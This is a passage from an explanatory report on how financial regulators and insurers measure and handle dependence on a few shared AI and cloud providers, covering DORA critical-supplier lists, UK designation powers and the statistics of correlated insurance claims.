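Designation could at least produce better data on how many people a fault affects. The July 2026 amendments make the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against providers of AI systems in designated services, and of most AI systems built on the provider's own model. The Office can inspect company offices, demand access to systems and order a company to keep data. Companies that refuse face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. The Office could use these powers to collect figures on the people affected, but only to enforce the Act, which an outage does not necessarily breach.

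### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial regulators measure dependence with information from the companies that buy the services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts for computing services and to record which services support critical functions. Supervisors can combine these registers to find suppliers on which many companies depend.

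Regulators then decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system. DORA requires them to consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. These criteria measure dependence better than a count of users does, because a supplier that ten large banks cannot replace may matter more than one that ten thousand small firms use occasionally.

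In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers, which had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors update the list every year.

Regulators therefore covered AI models mainly through the cloud companies. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon has a supplier on the list, but it would not if it bought the same model directly from Anthropic. A fault in the model would affect the bank either way, and supervising Amazon's data centres would do little to prevent it.

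In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators then supervise the supplier's services to the financial sector. Their rules took effect in January 2025, but by January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. That month, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate by the end of the year the AI and cloud providers it considered critical.

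The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally but can't make binding rules, suggested indicators for monitoring AI in October 2025. They cover how critical the services that rely on AI are, how few suppliers provide it, and how hard those suppliers would be to replace. The board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked good data. How easily a supplier could be replaced is especially hard to judge from a contract, because a bank may have a second model available but never have tested its fraud checks with that model.

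### Why insurers fear simultaneous claims

An insurer can usually cope with one large claim because it can cap what it pays under each policy and pass some of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

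Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year.

| Cause of claims | Average claims a year | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| A separate fault at each customer | $100 million | $80 million to $120 million in about 95% of years |
| One fault that hits every customer | $100 million | nothing in 99% of years, $10 billion in the other 1% |

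The average yearly loss is the same whether customers' faults are separate or shared. An insurer that collected $130 million a year in premiums would almost always have enough to cover separate faults, but paying for one year in which a shared fault hit every customer would take nearly 77 years of premiums.

Even a weak link between customers matters. If *N* is the number of customers, *p* is the chance of a claim and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' claims, the standard deviation of the number of claims is:

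√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ))

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. The standard deviation of its total claims is about 10 claims, or $10 million, if the claims are uncorrelated, but about 100 claims, or $100 million, if the correlation between them is 0.01. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but it helps much less if the new customers depend on the same provider as the old ones.

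Insurers call this build-up of linked risks accumulation and estimate it using scenarios. In *Cloud Down* (2018), the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated the losses if a cyber incident took one of the three largest cloud providers offline in the United States for three to six days. The estimated total was $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, or about a fifth.

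The scenario is old, so its dollar figures are out of date, and it concerns cloud computing rather than AI models. It also assumes an outage far longer than most AI outages. Grok's outage on 3 September 2026, the longest of the three that day, lasted about a twentieth of three days. AIR sold its models to insurers, as CyberCube does, and alarming scenarios help to sell them. But insurers also have a reason to want realistic numbers, because an insurer that overestimates its risks loses customers to cheaper rivals.

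None of those three outages outlasted the waiting period in a typical cyber policy, so most policies would have paid nothing for the interruption, even if thousands of companies had lost work. Waiting periods protect insurers from short, widespread failures like those shared models have produced so far.

They do not protect insurers from a model that keeps working but gives harmful answers. Claims over such answers would more likely come under liability policies, which cover harm to other people. In January 2026 Verisk, AIR's parent company, introduced wording that American insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. An insurer that adds it no longer has to estimate how many of its customers use the same model, but those customers lose cover for those harms.

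Insurers that keep the risk need to know how often providers fail, and providers' public status pages are a poor guide. Depending on the counting rules, the failures on 3 September could count as one or seven at Anthropic, where seven models were affected, and as one or two at OpenAI, where errors returned after the first fix. The count can also rise when a provider launches more products or starts reporting smaller faults. The share of requests that failed, measured the same way at every provider, would be more useful for setting premiums, but it would still miss wrong answers that arrived on time.
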